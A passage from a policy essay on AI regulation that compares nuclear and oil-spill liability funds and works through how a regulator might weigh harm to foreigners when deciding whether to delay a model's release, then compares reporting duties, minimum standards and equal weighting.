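The nuclear liability system did poorly in its most important case, the Chernobyl accident. The Soviet Union had joined neither of the two main liability treaties at the time, and it paid nothing to farmers in other countries whose milk and vegetables became unsafe to sell. Tran adds that the two treaties worked independently until the late 1980s, so an accident in a country that belonged to one didn't automatically create rights for victims in a country that belonged to the other. China, which has many reactors, has joined neither treaty.

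If the same three layers covered AI, they would provide €1.5 billion. For the attack on hospitals in southern Africa, that would be about €750,000 for each of the 2,000 deaths, before paying for any other damage. This is far more than the families would be likely to win in court. But the fund would be useless against a pandemic that killed millions of people, which might bankrupt even the governments behind it.

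Tran also thinks it would be hard to decide who should count as the operator. A nuclear plant has one large, easily identified operator, but an AI product may combine an American model, a Kenyan start-up's software and a hospital's own settings. The start-up could never afford €700 million of insurance. Making the original model's developer liable for the most severe harms would be simpler, since it usually has the most money and the most control over safeguards. This would be unfair if a customer had deliberately removed those safeguards, so the developer should be able to recover money from that customer after the victims have been paid.

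Environmental harm shows the limits of such funds. Tran points out that private insurance is poorly suited to damage that builds up slowly and affects everyone a little. Oil spills are an easier case, and an international fund financed by companies that receive oil by sea has compensated victims since the 1970s. Yet when the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the shipowner's insurance and the fund together could pay only about €170 million, while Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.4 billion. A fund for AI would need to grow with the industry, perhaps through a charge on developers' revenue, or victims of AI harm could face a similar gap.

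### A release decision, worked through

To see how the parts fit together, suppose a regulator is deciding whether to delay a new model for six months while the developer fixes its safeguards. Its best estimates, in billions of dollars, are as follows:

| | Losses avoided by the delay | Cost of the delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At home** | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| **Abroad** | 10 | 4 | +6 |

With a foreign weight of *w*, the net value of the delay is −1 + 6*w* billion dollars. If the regulator ignores foreigners, the delay loses $1 billion and fails. It passes once *w* is above 1/6, meaning a dollar of loss abroad counts for more than about 17 cents of loss at home. With equal weight, the delay is worth $5 billion.

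However, the answer depends on estimates that could easily be wrong. Suppose the delay is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $200 billion at home and $1 trillion abroad. The figures above then assume that waiting lowers the disaster's probability by one percentage point. Halving or doubling that number changes the decision completely:

| Reduction in probability | Net gain at home | Net gain abroad | Does the delay pass? |
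|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | −$2 billion | +$1 billion | No, even with equal weight |
| 1 percentage point | −$1 billion | +$6 billion | Yes, if *w* is above 1/6 |
| 2 percentage points | +$1 billion | +$16 billion | Yes, even if *w* is 0 |

The choice of *w* matters only if the true reduction is between about 0.6 and 1.5 points. Nobody can currently estimate the risk from a new model that precisely. A regulator would do better to spend months testing the model than debating whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.5.

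Uncertainty doesn't always weaken the case for delay, though. If reductions of 0.5 and 2 points are equally likely, the average is 1.25 points, and the delay passes once *w* is above about 0.06. This reasoning works only if officials have some basis for thinking the two are equally likely.

The value of foreign lives can matter even more than the weight. Suppose $8 billion of the losses avoided abroad consists of about 560 deaths, which officials have valued at $14.2 million each. If they switched to $500,000 each, the losses avoided abroad would fall from $10 billion to about $2.3 billion, less than the $4 billion cost of the delay there. The delay would then fail at every weight, and giving foreigners more weight would strengthen the case for immediate release. (If most of the $4 billion also consisted of deaths, among patients waiting for the model, it would shrink too.)

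Officials could publish the weight on foreign harm at which the delay breaks even, along with a realistic range for each of these estimates. A minister who allowed the release would then have to defend treating a dollar of harm abroad as worth less than 17 cents. If some values within those ranges meant that the delay would not break even at any weight, the minister could reasonably ask for better evidence or order a shorter delay to collect it.

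### Three designs compared

A legislature could write a globally oriented mandate in three main ways. It could impose a **reporting duty**, which requires the regulator to publish effects on foreigners but leaves it free to ignore them. It could set a **minimum standard** that applies regardless of the victims' nationality, such as a ban on releasing any model with more than a 0.5% chance of causing over 50 deaths in one attack anywhere. Or it could require **equal weighting**, so that harm to foreigners counts as much as harm to citizens in every decision (*w* = 1).

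In the release example, a regulator with only a reporting duty would publish the $6 billion that foreigners would gain from a delay, but could still approve the model because the delay would cost its own country $1 billion. Equal weighting would require the delay. Under the minimum standard, the decision would depend on the model's test results. If the chance of a deadly attack was 2%, the developer would have to wait even if the delay cost foreigners far more than it saved them. If the chance was 0.4%, the developer could release the model even if waiting would have done much more good than harm.

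The table compares how the designs would cope with four practical problems.

| Problem | Reporting duty | Minimum standard | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | Full reports could help attackers | Officials can publish the result and keep the test secret | Outsiders can't check a calculation based on secret estimates |
| **Rival states** | Little effect on competition | Manageable if the rules are narrow | Rivals' gains and losses count too |
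| **Agency capacity** | Cheap, but officials may do it badly | Needs skilled testers | Needs testers, economists and data from every country |
| **Political survival** | Easy to pass and easy to ignore | Best, since residents benefit from the same rule | Worst, since residents sometimes pay mainly for foreigners' benefit |

#### Secrecy

If a regulator publicly reported that a model could disable a particular brand of hospital equipment, criminals would learn what to try. The regulator could publish only the totals and send the details privately to the governments whose hospitals are at risk. But it would need to trust those governments, and some might use the information in their own attacks.

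A minimum standard is easier to combine with secrecy than equal weighting is, because the public needs to know only whether the model passed. Foreigners would still have to trust the regulator unless their own evaluators could repeat the test. The result of equal weighting depends on dozens of estimates. If officials can't publish them, they could reach almost any answer they liked, and nobody outside the agency could challenge it.

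#### Rival states

A legislature could limit the foreign harms a regulator must weigh to deaths, serious injuries and damage to essential services. Equal weighting would also require an American regulator to count the profits of Chinese companies, which would strengthen critics' objection that a country shouldn't restrain its own developers to protect the people of a hostile one. That objection is weak when civilian lives are at stake, since few people think that patients in a Chinese hospital deserve less protection from criminals because of their government's policies.

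A rival government might also exaggerate the harm to its people to slow down a competitor. Consultation makes this easier, and under equal weighting a large enough claim could decide the case. The regulator could require evidence, but checking the claims would take time, whereas a fixed test leaves rivals much less to manipulate.

None of the designs binds developers in other countries. That matters little for duties that place a small burden on developers, such as monitoring agents, but it is a serious objection to a standard that would hold back the most capable models for a year.

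#### Agency capacity

The EU's experience suggests that a reporting duty can fail even in a large and well-funded administration. Officials with many other things to assess will write a sentence about foreign effects and move on. A separate unit with its own staff and the power to send back inadequate reports would help.

Equal weighting is the most demanding option for the agency because it requires an estimate of every significant gain and loss in every country. A small regulator could easily spend its whole budget on these estimates and have nothing left for testing models. The minimum standard limits the work to a few dangerous capabilities. Testers must determine whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the answer doesn't depend on where that person lives. They would still struggle to tell a 0.4% risk from a 0.6% one, so the standard would probably list forbidden capabilities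 and required safeguards instead of a probability.

#### Political survival

The reporting duty would be the easiest to pass because it costs companies almost nothing. For the same reason, few people would defend it if a new government told officials to stop, as happened with the American figures for climate damage.

Equal weighting would be easy to attack. In the release example, opponents could truthfully say that the regulator had cost the country $1 billion to help foreigners. That is only about $3 for each American, but voters may remember the principle more than the amount. Foreign governments could remove the complaint by paying the $1 billion, which would still leave their people $5 billion better off, but each would prefer to let the others pay.

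The minimum standard applies equally to the regulator's own citizens and to foreigners. A company that wanted to repeal the duty to monitor its agents would therefore have to argue for less protection for voters in Ohio as well as for people in Melbourne. This political safeguard is weaker for a risk that falls only on foreigners, such as an attack on equipment used only in southern African hospitals. A legislature could exempt that risk from the standard without losing any votes at home, although the reporting duty would at least require officials to state how many people the exemption might kill.
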